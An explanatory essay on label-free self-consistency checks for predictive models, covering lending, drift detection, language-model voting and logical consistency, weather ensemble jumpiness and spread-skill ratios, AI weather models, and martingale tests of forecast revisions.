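# Self-consistency checks on model predictions: comparison with past predictions and with perturbed models

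## What the checks compare and what a difference can show

A self-consistency check tests a predictive model without using the correct answers. It compares the model's current output with either an earlier prediction from the same model or a prediction from a slightly altered copy. Such checks are useful when the ground truth (the actual outcome or correct answer) comes late or never, as is normal for many models that sort people, payments and patients.

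Consumer lenders, for example, never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the records of 390,644 loan applications that the American online lender LendingClub funded or rejected in 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. The other 337,277 applicants got no loan, so a model that scored them as bad risks could be wrong about most of them and the records would look the same. The accepted borrowers are also not a representative sample of the rejected applicants. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and turned away the people it judged most likely to default.

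In other fields, people do learn the correct answers, but only after a delay. Solozobov (2026) calls this delay a "blind period" in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Card fraud comes to light days or weeks after the payment, when customers complain, and clinical outcomes can take months or years. Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check the prediction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that nobody can verify a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if the suspect is in jail.

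In the meantime, a lender can make two comparisons. It can compare an applicant's score today with the score the model gave the same applicant last month (or, more coarsely, today's mix of scores with last year's). It can also run the same application through perturbed variants, which are copies of the model with slightly altered parameters, or models retrained with a different random seed or a different sample of past loans. A set of variants run on the same input is an ensemble, and the standard deviation of its predictions is its spread. In either comparison, the past score or the variant's prediction is the reference prediction, and the measured difference between it and the current output is the divergence.

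### Bias, variance and drift

Statisticians and lawyers use "bias" for different things. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes statistical bias, which distorts a result systematically, from random error, which may distort it on one occasion but balances out on average. American courts use the word to mean discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, or applying a rule that falls harder on one group. The measurable sign of discrimination is a group disparity, a gap in error rates between groups of people. A model can have statistical bias without a group disparity, or the reverse. A model that overstates everybody's risk by 12 points has a large bias and need not have any group disparity. A model that overstates risk by 6 points for one half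 of the applicants and understates it by 6 for the other has an average error of zero, but there is a disparity between the two groups that disadvantages the first.

Variance is the part of the error that changes when someone retrains or perturbs the model. Calibration is a separate property, which a model has if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events it gives a 20% probability should happen 20% of the time. Measuring calibration requires outcomes, so self-consistency checks can't measure it. When outcomes are unavailable, some monitoring tools assume the model is calibrated. NannyML, an open-source package, estimates accuracy from the model's predicted probabilities, which works as long as they are calibrated. Solozobov notes that they become miscalibrated when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and that the accuracy estimate is then usually too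 high.

That change is one of three kinds of drift, meaning lasting change over time. In lending, the inputs drift if the lender starts advertising to students and its applicants get younger. The relation between inputs and outcomes drifts if a recession makes people default more often at the same incomes and debts. The model drifts if a supplier replaces it or an engineer alters it. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), drift in the inputs is usually called "virtual" or "data" drift, and drift in the relation is called "real" or "concept" drift. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining after a change in the relation, but reweighting the data or collecting more after a change in the inputs, because retraining in that case wastes labels and can damage calibration.

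The three kinds differ in how easy they are to detect. A fixed model returns the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever has happened to the borrowers since, so comparing its predictions with past ones cannot reveal a change in the relation alone. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and withholding the fraud labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught the drift in every monitoring window when the inputs had changed, but missed it when only the relation had.

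In practice, people mostly monitor what they can observe directly. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found that shifts in a model's outputs are among the most frequently monitored properties, while only two sources monitor the relation between inputs and outcomes. They point out that a shift in the outputs does not by itself establish that the predictions have got worse.

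### Why the truth cancels

A little algebra shows both why these checks work without labels and where they fail. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements, and the rest of the error as random. Write b for the first part, the bias, and e for the second. Then:

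current output = truth + b + e

reference prediction = truth + b′ + e′

divergence = (b − b′) + (e − e′)

The truth appears in both of the first two lines, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, and the comparison can be made without knowing it. Subtraction also cancels any error that b and b′ share, so comparing the two predictions cannot reveal that error.

Suppose the truth is 50, the model's current output is 62 and the reference prediction is 60. The divergence is 2 and the error is 12. Someone who sees only the two predictions would probably be reassured. Other combinations are just as possible:

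| Truth | Current output | Reference prediction | Divergence | Error of current output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| 50 | 51 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the current output is exactly right and the reference prediction is wrong. When two predictions of the same quantity differ, at least one of them is wrong. We can conclude that the current one is wrong only if further conditions hold about the reference prediction and about what has changed since it was made.

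A single divergence of 2 also leaves open whether it comes from bias or from chance. Both predictions could have a bias of 11, with random errors of +1 and −1, or they could have biases of 12 and 10 and no random error. Repeating the comparison over many cases helps separate bias from chance. If the random errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5, a single divergence has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of 2 could easily be chance. Over 400 cases, the standard deviation of the average divergence falls to about 0.35, and an average gap of 2 is very unlikely to be chance. But the average converges on b − b′, the difference between the two biases, so more data gives a more precise estimate of that difference without showing how large either bias is.

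Perturbed variants usually have the same design, the same kind of training data and the same mistaken labels as the original model. They therefore share most of their bias, and the spread of an ensemble mostly measures variance. For example, if five variants predict 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 when the true value is 50, their standard deviation is 1.4 but their average is wrong by 12.

The cancellation also requires both predictions to target the same true value. If a borrower loses her job between two scorings, her true risk may rise from 50 to 55, and a model that was right both times will then show a divergence of 5.

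### Setting a threshold

Two predictions from a sound system will seldom match exactly, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a difference counts as an alarm. The principled way to do this is to record the differences that occur when nothing is wrong and place the threshold so that only a small chosen share of them lies above it. With 1,000 recorded differences and a share of 5%, the threshold goes at about the 950th, counting up from the smallest. A difference above the threshold when nothing is wrong is a false alarm. As long as conditions stay the same, false alarms occur at the chosen rate, so a lender that checks once a week at 5% should expect two or three a year.

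*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to classifiers with a monitor called D3M. D3M first draws a batch of unlabelled inputs from data like the training data. It then samples many alternative sets of predictions for the batch from a probabilistic last layer of the network, which works much like running many perturbed variants of the model. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's normal predictions. Repeating this over many batches gives a list of maximum disagreement rates on normal data. Once the model is in use, D3M computes the same number for each new batch and raises an alarm if it falls in the top fraction α of the list. If nothing has changed, this happens with probability α.

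The choice of α sets the rate of false alarms, but the share of real failures the monitor misses also varies with the data and the batch size. With α at 10% and batches of ten inputs, D3M detected 38% of the real deteriorations on heart-disease records from different hospitals, 40% on everyday photographs and 89% on slides of lymph-node tissue. With batches of 50, it detected 69%, 74% and 99%. On hospital admission records, where the patients changed over the years but the model's accuracy hardly did, the monitor correctly raised few alarms.

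The result of a check depends on the period used to measure the "normal" differences. If the model and its variants were already wrong by 12 in that period, the error is part of the baseline and will never set off an alarm. Naveed and colleagues also note that the same metric can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. Many organisations use a rule of thumb instead of measuring normal differences. In finance, a common rule is to act when the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of scores has moved from a reference distribution, exceeds 0.2. Solozobov observes that such rules have no known error rates. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live use.

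### Majority voting and logical checks

In work on language models, "self-consistency" usually refers to a way of choosing an answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method, which samples several chains of reasoning from one model on one question and returns the most common final answer. The model doesn't change between samples, so the method involves no past prediction or perturbed model. But errors shared across samples undermine it too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.38 on a set of questions about videos, against 78.54 for one ordinary call, because the runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched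 the reasoning mode of two models on and off without altering their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons, although the models also made fewer mistakes.

Logical consistency checks compare a model's answers to different but related questions. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it does not, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, though the check does not show which. This is stronger evidence than any divergence can provide because of how the errors combine. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, so any excess equals the sum of the two errors. A tendency to say "yes" too readily would cancel out between two answers to the same question, but here it counts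 twice. Errors in opposite directions still cancel, so a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes this check.

The main finding on such checks, from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), is that across a range of language models, the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate. The researchers scored inconsistency with a statistical measure and by the profit a trader could lock in by betting against the forecasts. A trader could do this if, for example, a model gave both American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because better models do better at both. Adjusting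 a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy.

Newer models still break at least the harder of these rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple checks, but Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found many violations in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Moving its forecasts onto a fully consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking another language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the score 4% worse. A model that Yuan and colleagues trained for the task improved the score by 9.3%, but most of that gain seems to come from reading the forecaster's written reasoning, because the gain shrank to 2.7% without that reasoning.

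## Weather forecasts: earlier runs and perturbed runs

Weather services compare each forecast with earlier runs and with perturbed runs, and they learn the outcome within about two weeks. A centre that runs a 15-day forecast every 12 hours forecasts each day's weather about 30 times before that day arrives. Most large centres also run an ensemble each time, usually of 20 to 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has done so regularly since December 1992. The archives hold thousands of cases in which forecasts differed, along with the errors that followed, so researchers can check whether the differences predict the errors.

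Meteorologists were looking for such a predictor before then. *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC* (Wobus and Kalnay, 1993) describes a system that the American National Meteorological Center had run since 1990 to predict the skill of its global forecasts for one to six days ahead. One input was how closely the forecasts of several centres agreed.

### Comparing successive forecasts for the same day

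Forecasters compare two runs by taking the difference between their predictions for the same time, such as the temperature at noon on Saturday. The actual temperature is the same for both runs, so it cancels exactly, and the difference between the predictions equals the difference between their errors. But the newer run starts from more recent observations, so it should differ somewhat from the older one.

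Richardson (2024), in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Reading, gives an example of an acceptable change and an unacceptable one. On Monday, an ensemble predicts that a tropical cyclone will come ashore somewhere in Texas. Tuesday's ensemble is consistent with Monday's if it narrows the landfall to one stretch of the Texan coast, but not if it moves the landfall to Florida, where no member had put it on Monday. Forecasters call the second kind of change "jumpiness".

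Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, measured the inconsistency between successive forecasts over north-western Europe, mainly using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which shows the large-scale flow. They divided the average difference between two forecasts made 12 hours apart by the average standard deviation of the two maps, so that differences would count for less where the maps themselves varied a lot. They called a change larger than half the usual one a "flip". Two consecutive flips in opposite directions make a "flip-flop", and three alternating flips make a "flip-flop-flip".

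The study began with a week of inconsistent forecasts in February 2008. ECMWF's forecast for noon on 23 February, made seven and a half days ahead, showed a ridge of high pressure over the United Kingdom. In the forecast made 12 hours later, the ridge had largely gone and the flow ran from west to east. The next forecast, after another 12 hours, showed the ridge again. The ensemble average followed the main forecast closely, with somewhat smaller jumps.

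### Extrapolating the trend

Forecasters call a forecast chart a "prog" and the rate at which it changes from run to run "d(prog)/dt". A rule of thumb, also called d(prog)/dt, is that a trend between runs will probably continue. If the last three forecasts for Saturday were 10, 12 and 14 degrees, a forecaster following the rule will guess 15 or 16. Forecasters also used the size of the change between runs to judge how wrong the latest forecast might be.

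Hamill (2003) tested both uses in *Evaluating forecasters' rules of thumb*. Such tests are difficult mainly because weather centres keep changing their models, so a long record of forecasts mixes the behaviour of many versions. Hamill avoided this problem by using a single "frozen" model, a coarse version of the medium-range model of the American National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), to produce forecasts for 23 years of past weather. He examined temperatures about a mile up, at selected locations, from January to March, which gave 2,070 days. Extrapolating the trend across recent runs had little value, and the size of the discrepancy between those runs was only slightly informative about the accuracy of the latest one.

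This was one coarse model in one season, but there is good reason to expect the same elsewhere. Hewson (2017), in *Forecast Jumpiness*, a set of ECMWF training slides, points out that among any three consecutive forecasts, the second change should go the same way as the first about half the time, so neither a trend nor a reversal should be surprising. If each run makes full use of the observations available to it, nobody can predict the next change from the last one, a requirement that statisticians can test formally. Hewson adds that older forecasting systems responded more slowly to new observations and were sometimes "playing catch up", so extrapolating their trends may once have worked. If so, the rule of thumb worked because of a real fault, and stopped working when the centres fixed it.

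### Whether a jump signals a worse forecast

Zsótér and colleagues grouped ECMWF's forecasts from three summers by how many flips came just before each one, from none to three, and compared the errors. They then grouped the same forecasts into four classes by ensemble spread. Errors rose clearly with spread but only weakly with the number of flips.

In a later study, *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) used ensemble forecasts from ECMWF, the British Met Office and NCEP for the 2019 to 2021 hurricane seasons. They measured how far each ensemble member placed the storm to the left or right of its actual track, because this matters most for where the storm comes ashore. Each of their 139 cases is a storm at a particular time, with at least six consecutive forecasts from every centre, made between 72 and 12 hours ahead.

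Comparing two whole ensembles takes more than subtracting one average from the other. For ensembles f and g, Richardson and colleagues used

d(f, g) = average |fᵢ − gⱼ| − ½ average |fᵢ − fⱼ| − ½ average |gᵢ − gⱼ|

The first average is over all pairs with one member from each ensemble, and the other two are over all pairs within one ensemble, including each member paired with itself. If one ensemble has members at 0 and 20 km and the next has them at 40 and 60 km, then d = 40 − 5 − 5 = 30 km. If the members are instead at 0 and 100 km in the first ensemble and 40 and 140 km in the second, the shift is still 40 km but d = 70 − 25 − 25 = 20 km. The same shift therefore gives a smaller d when the ensembles are more uncertain. If each ensemble has only one member, d is the distance between the two members. If the observed position replaces one of the ensembles, the formula becomes the continuous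 ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of ensemble error on which lower is better.

For each centre, the table gives two correlations with the error of the current run: that of the divergence from the previous run, and that of the current ensemble's spread. (Richardson and colleagues measured spread by the average distance of members from their mean instead of the standard deviation.)

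| Centre and predictor of error | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours | 96 hours | 108 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, divergence | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ECMWF, spread | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Met Office, divergence | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Met Office, spread | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| NCEP, divergence | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| NCEP, spread | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

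Spread predicted error better than divergence in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For ECMWF at 108 hours, spread accounted for about 45% of the variation in error, and divergence for 8%. Richardson and colleagues advise forecasters not to treat consistency between runs as a sign of confidence.

Part of the explanation is probably statistical. The forecast tends to jump further on an uncertain day, but each jump is a single draw. If jumps follow a normal distribution, about one in twelve will be smaller than a tenth of their standard deviation, however uncertain the day. An ensemble of 50 members gives a much steadier estimate of the same uncertainty, and all 50 use the latest observations.

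Jumpiness correlated better with error when Richardson and colleagues averaged the divergence over a whole sequence of forecasts for the same time. The correlation with the sequence's average error was then 0.54 to 0.67. I don't think this is enough to justify the check. A sequence that starts far from the truth and moves steadily towards it has both a large average error and a large total change, so the two are correlated almost by construction. Richardson and colleagues also calculated an index that removes the overall change from first forecast to last and keeps only the back-and-forth changes. Its correlations with error were −0.30, −0.01 and −0.30, so the sequences that switched back and forth most were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The average over the sequence also includes the forecast made 12 hours ahead, by which time most decisions about evacuation have been made.

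Hewson shows a forecast for Christmas Day 2012 in Belgrade that changed abruptly five to six days ahead, and comments that a big jump between runs can mean that the system is reaching the right answer sooner.

### Too many jumps as a symptom

The jumps of a whole forecasting system can reveal a fault in that system, even though a single jump is little evidence about the forecast that contains it. In August 2020, ECMWF's ensemble for Hurricane Laura switched back and forth for two days between the western and the central coast of the Gulf of Mexico, while the Met Office and NCEP ensembles did not. Richardson and colleagues found that, as in this case, the jumpiest cases for one centre were seldom exceptional for another. A difficult atmosphere or a gap in the observations should have made all three centres' forecasts jump together, so the researchers suspect weaknesses in the individual systems,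 or chance effects from having too few ensemble members.

The members of NCEP's ensemble used to stay too close together, so the ensemble regularly left out possibilities that turned up in the next run. In September 2020, NCEP introduced a new model, better perturbations and ten more members. Richardson and colleagues found that NCEP's ensemble was significantly jumpier than the other two in the 64 cases before the upgrade, but found no significant difference in the 75 cases afterwards.

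Richardson's thesis works out how much jumpiness to expect from a perfectly reliable ensemble. Even such an ensemble will jump a little if it has 50 members, because they are only a sample of the possible outcomes. In ECMWF's forecasts of where new Atlantic storms would form, the jumpiest cases were well above that level, which points to a deficiency in the ensemble. The candidates Richardson found include a tendency for the model's storms to strengthen too early and too far east, and systematic differences between the starting conditions at midnight and at noon. He needed observations to establish the first, but not to measure the jumpiness.

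Few jumps between runs are much weaker evidence that a forecasting system is sound than frequent jumps are that it is flawed. The Met Office builds its ensemble partly from the previous run, which reduces the divergence between runs whether or not the forecast improves. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center also tend to move their official track less than the models do, to avoid having to move it back. A forecast can also change little from run to run while always placing the storm too far to the right of its true track.

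Past forecasts show users how much a storm's predicted position normally shifts from one run to the next. The average position of the storm in an ensemble moves sideways by about 80 to 90 km between the forecasts made 120 and 108 hours ahead, and by about 50 km between those made 72 and 60 hours ahead. A shift of 85 km at five days is therefore within the normal range.

### Perturbed starting conditions and perturbed physics

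An ensemble begins with an analysis, the centre's best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. The centre runs one forecast, called the control, from the unaltered analysis. It starts each of the other members from a slightly altered version, keeping the changes within the range of the analysis's uncertainty. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these small differences can grow into different weather a week later.

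Changing the starting conditions perturbs the model's input but not the model itself, so an ensemble made only this way would not account for errors in the model. Weather models use approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than their grid. Many centres therefore also vary these formulas, or their parameters, at random from member to member, which makes those members perturbed versions of the model. ECMWF's 50 perturbed members combine both methods.

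### Spread and error

How large should the error be for a given spread? Suppose that the truth y and the K members are all independent draws from one distribution with standard deviation σ. Nobody could then pick out the truth from among the members, and statisticians call them exchangeable. The truth misses the centre of the distribution by a random amount with variance σ². The average of the members, m, misses it by a smaller amount with variance σ²/K. The two misses are independent, so their variances add:

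average of (m − y)² = σ² + σ²/K = ((K + 1)/K) σ²

The spread of the ensemble estimates σ. Taking square roots gives the relation that Rozet, Ohana and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Latent Space*, use to judge simulations of fluids:

error of the mean ≈ √((K + 1)/K) × spread

The factor is 1.22 for two members, 1.05 for ten and 1.01 for 50. Dividing the right-hand side by the actual error gives the spread-skill ratio, which should be 1. Both quantities are averages over many cases, because the error on any one day is a single random draw and may be close to zero even when the spread is large.

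Now give every member the same bias c. The average of the members moves by c, so

squared error = ((K + 1)/K) × spread² + c²

With K = 50, a spread of 1 and a bias of c = 1, the squared error is 1.02 + 1 = 2.02, so the error is about 1.42, compared with 1.01 without the bias. The spread is 1 in both cases, because adding the same amount to every member does not change the distances between them. A service therefore needs the outcomes, not just the ensemble, to see the ratio fall to 0.71.

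Even when the outcomes are known, a low ratio is not enough to identify the fault. An ensemble with no bias and a spread of 1, on days when the true uncertainty is 1.41, has the same squared error of 2.02. Rozet and colleagues therefore treat a ratio below 1 as a sign of either bias or too little spread. The "reliability budget" in Richardson's thesis helps to tell these apart. It splits the average squared difference between forecast and observation into bias, spread, observation error and a remainder. Observation error matters because a rain gauge measures one spot, while a model with a 20 km grid predicts an average over 400 square kilometres. That mismatch may account for some of the apparent lack of spread.

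Rozet and colleagues also warn that a ratio of 1 is necessary for a perfect forecast but not sufficient. It is easy to build bad ensembles that pass:

- Let the true uncertainty be 1 and the shared bias 1, and inflate the spread to 1.41. The spread now covers the bias as well, and the ratio is exactly 1.
- Let the true uncertainty be 1 on half of the days and 3 on the rest, and give the ensemble a spread of 2.24 every day. The ratio over the whole period is 1, but the spread never tells anybody which days are risky.
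- Fill the ensemble with the weather of randomly chosen past years. The truth is exchangeable with these members as long as the climate holds still, so the ratio is 1, though the forecast contains nothing about this particular week.

### Rank histograms

A rank histogram counts how often, across many cases, the observation falls in each position among the ensemble members sorted from lowest to highest. With nine members there are ten positions: one below the lowest, eight between neighbours and one above the highest. If the observation is exchangeable with the members, each position should receive a tenth of the cases, and the histogram will be flat.

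The histogram is high at both ends when an ensemble has too little spread, because too many observations fall outside the range of the members. It is high in the middle when the ensemble has too much spread. A bias tilts the histogram. In the example with c = 1, about 84% of the observations fall in the lower half of the ensemble. The histogram therefore distinguishes the biased ensemble from the overconfident one, which the ratio could not do. It would also detect the first of the three bad ensembles above, but not the one made of past years, which produces a flat histogram.

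### AI weather models

Neural networks trained on past weather now compete with the physical models, and several of them produce ensembles. FGN, from Google DeepMind, does this by altering the network's own parameters. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how it works:

1. The developers train four networks of about 180 million parameters each, from different random starting values.
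2. To begin a forecast, one of the four receives the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart.
3. The program draws 32 random numbers from a normal distribution.
4. These numbers enter all the layers of the network that rescale its internal signals, and so change how it computes. The effect is to replace the parameters θ* with θ* + Δε, where ε is the list of 32 numbers and Δ is a matrix that the network learned in training.
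5. The altered network predicts the weather six hours ahead, everywhere on the globe at once.
6. The prediction becomes part of the next input, the program draws 32 new numbers, and the process repeats. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.
7. Each of the four networks produces 14 such forecasts, which gives 56 members.

Training sets the size of FGN's perturbations. For each training example, FGN makes two predictions, x₁ and x₂, and its developers minimise a version of the CRPS, which is the average distance of the two predictions from the truth minus half the distance between them. If the predictions are too close together, the second term subtracts too little, and if they are too scattered, the first term grows too much. The score is lowest on average when the predictions vary as much as the real outcomes do. FGN's spread carries information about error because its developers fitted it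 to millions of known outcomes. If someone randomly changes another network's parameters by an amount chosen by hand, the resulting spread may not carry that information.

The method also limits how the members can differ. One step of the forecast consists of 87 million numbers, but for a given input and network it can vary in only 32 independent ways. This helps keep each member physically coherent across the globe. It also means that an error outside those 32 directions will not show up in the spread of that network's members. Training four networks adds some variety, but they share a design and training data.

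Two other models leave the parameters fixed. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, starts each step from random noise and refines it repeatedly into a plausible state of the atmosphere. FourCastNet 3, from NVIDIA and partner institutions, takes a random noise pattern as an extra input (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025, *FourCastNet 3*).

| Model | Source of variation | Members | Test year | Spread-skill ratio |
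|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | Perturbed parameters, four networks | 56 | 2023 | Close to 1 at all lead times |
| GenCast | Random noise, refined step by step | 56 | 2023 | Good, slightly worse than FGN for the first 5 to 7 days |
| FourCastNet 3 | Random noise as an extra input | 50 | 2020 | Approaching 1 |

Alet and colleagues tested the version of GenCast that Google runs in practice, which they note is slightly less well calibrated than the original. FGN was also more accurate than GenCast, with a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Bonev and colleagues also published rank histograms for FourCastNet 3. These show that the ensemble has slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours and then too little, which the phrase "approaching 1" doesn't convey. The histogram flattens only gradually after that.

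These results are strong, but the data used as truth are not independent of the models. Alet and colleagues measured FGN's error against the starting conditions of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, and they had used earlier years of the same product for the last part of FGN's training. Bonev and colleagues trained and tested FourCastNet 3 on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Both products combine observations with a physical model. If that model makes the same mistake every year, a network can learn the mistake, reproduce it in every member and still score a ratio of 1. Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they had little trust in their rainfall data.

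*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, September 2026) examines that weakness in Africa, where ERA5 has known biases because weather stations are scarce. It compares rainfall forecasts from FGN, GenCast and the older GraphCast, which makes a single forecast rather than an ensemble, against those from ECMWF's physical ensemble. No record of African rainfall is good enough to serve as the truth, so the researchers used three, each of which blends satellite and rain-gauge data differently. They also recalibrated every model before the comparison, using past cases to learn what distribution of rainfall tends to follow each forecast.

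The AI models outperformed ECMWF by a median of about 5%. They did better in wet regions, while ECMWF did better in dry highlands, which Nath and colleagues attribute to its finer grid capturing the effect of mountains on rain. All 56 members of FGN use the coarser grid, so their forecasts for a mountain valley can agree and still be wrong. After recalibration, GraphCast's single forecast was about as good as FGN's ensemble over the period both covered, although FGN was significantly better at longer lead times. So past outcomes, when available, can supply much of the information about uncertainty that people otherwise get from perturbed runs, at least for the first days of a forecast.

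Much less is known about how AI models' forecasts change from one run to the next. Richardson's thesis reports an impression among ECMWF's analysts that these forecasts jump less than the centre's single physical forecast. This would not be surprising even if the AI models were no more accurate, because most of the early ones predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, and Zsótér and colleagues had already found that the average of an ensemble flip-flops less than its control forecast.

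## Probability forecasts whose revisions can be predicted

A single jump between successive weather forecasts is poor evidence about their accuracy, but a pattern across many revisions of probability forecasts can be much better evidence. If today's forecasts can be used to predict which way they will be revised on average, they don't fully use the information already available.

Suppose an analyst gives a merger a 60% chance of going through, but expects that next week she will, on average, give it 70%. Her reasons for expecting the rise are things she already knows, so she should say 70% today. Only new information can justify a later change, and she has no reason to expect it to move her forecast up or down on average.

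### The martingale property

Let A be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let Iₜ stand for everything the forecaster knows at time t. Her forecast is the expected value of A given that knowledge: pₜ = E[A | Iₜ]. If she forgets nothing, her later knowledge Iₜ₊₁ includes Iₜ. The law of total expectation says that if we average the expectations she might hold after learning something, weighting each by its probability, we get back the expectation she held before. So

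E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[A | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[A | Iₜ] = pₜ

Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If we average again, over all the occasions on which she gave the same forecast, we get E[pₜ₊₁ | pₜ] = pₜ, which outsiders can check without knowing what she knew. For example, across all the events to which she gave 60%, her next forecasts should average 60%.

The property concerns the average revision, so a forecast can satisfy it even if nearly all its revisions are in the same direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe. If the chance of a gaffe is 10% a week and five weeks remain, he has a 59% chance of winning. A week without a gaffe raises this to 66%, and a gaffe cuts it to zero. The forecast will probably rise next week, but its expected value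 is 0.9 × 66%, still 59%.

The derivation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, whereas a test averages over what happened. The two agree only if her probabilities match the actual frequencies. A forecaster who starts with the wrong probabilities but updates them correctly will therefore also make predictable revisions, as the evidence gradually corrects her.

A test can therefore multiply each revision by any quantity that was known beforehand and check whether the products average zero, as they should. Different tests use different quantities. Economists started with the previous revision.

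### Economic forecasts

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Nobody can list all that information, so he tested a weaker requirement that uses only past forecasts, namely that revisions should not correlate with earlier revisions. In 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, the correlation was positive, so revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

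Suppose each revision is on average half the size of the one before, and a forecaster has just cut next year's growth forecast from 3.0% to 2.6%. Readers should expect further cuts of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 percentage points and so on, which add up to another 0.4 points. The published forecast has moved only half as far as the news justified, and a reader who knows the pattern can revise it to 2.2% immediately.

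*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) examined about 1,200 forecast revisions from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. It found that the forecasters were slow to incorporate news, which is consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes. Hurricane forecasters limit changes to their official track forecasts for a similar reason. Later studies found both positive and negative correlations between successive revisions. Economists usually interpret a positive correlation as smoothing and a negative one as overreaction, according to *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* (2013).

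A forecaster who smooths on purpose may have a good private estimate. The test then finds a fault in the published number, which clients rely on, but not in the forecaster's understanding. An average of several forecasts can also have predictable revisions, even when each forecaster responds correctly to news. Suppose four forecasters each publish once every four months, in different months, and news arrives that should lower all their growth forecasts by 0.4 points. Each makes the whole cut in her next forecast, but the average falls by 0.1 points a month for four months because it still includes forecasts made before the news.

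### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Forecasts of quantities such as growth have no fixed scale, so it is hard to say when they move too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of such forecasts could be common for a rational forecaster if sufficiently extreme outcomes are possible. But probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much they can reasonably move.

Augenblick and Rabin define the movement of a belief as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. For one revision from p to p′,

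movement − uncertainty reduction = (p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The first factor, 2p − 1, is known before the revision, so for a martingale the product averages zero. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction. People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain. Beliefs tend to drift back towards 50% if movement exceeds uncertainty reduction on average, and away from 50% if it falls short.

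Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

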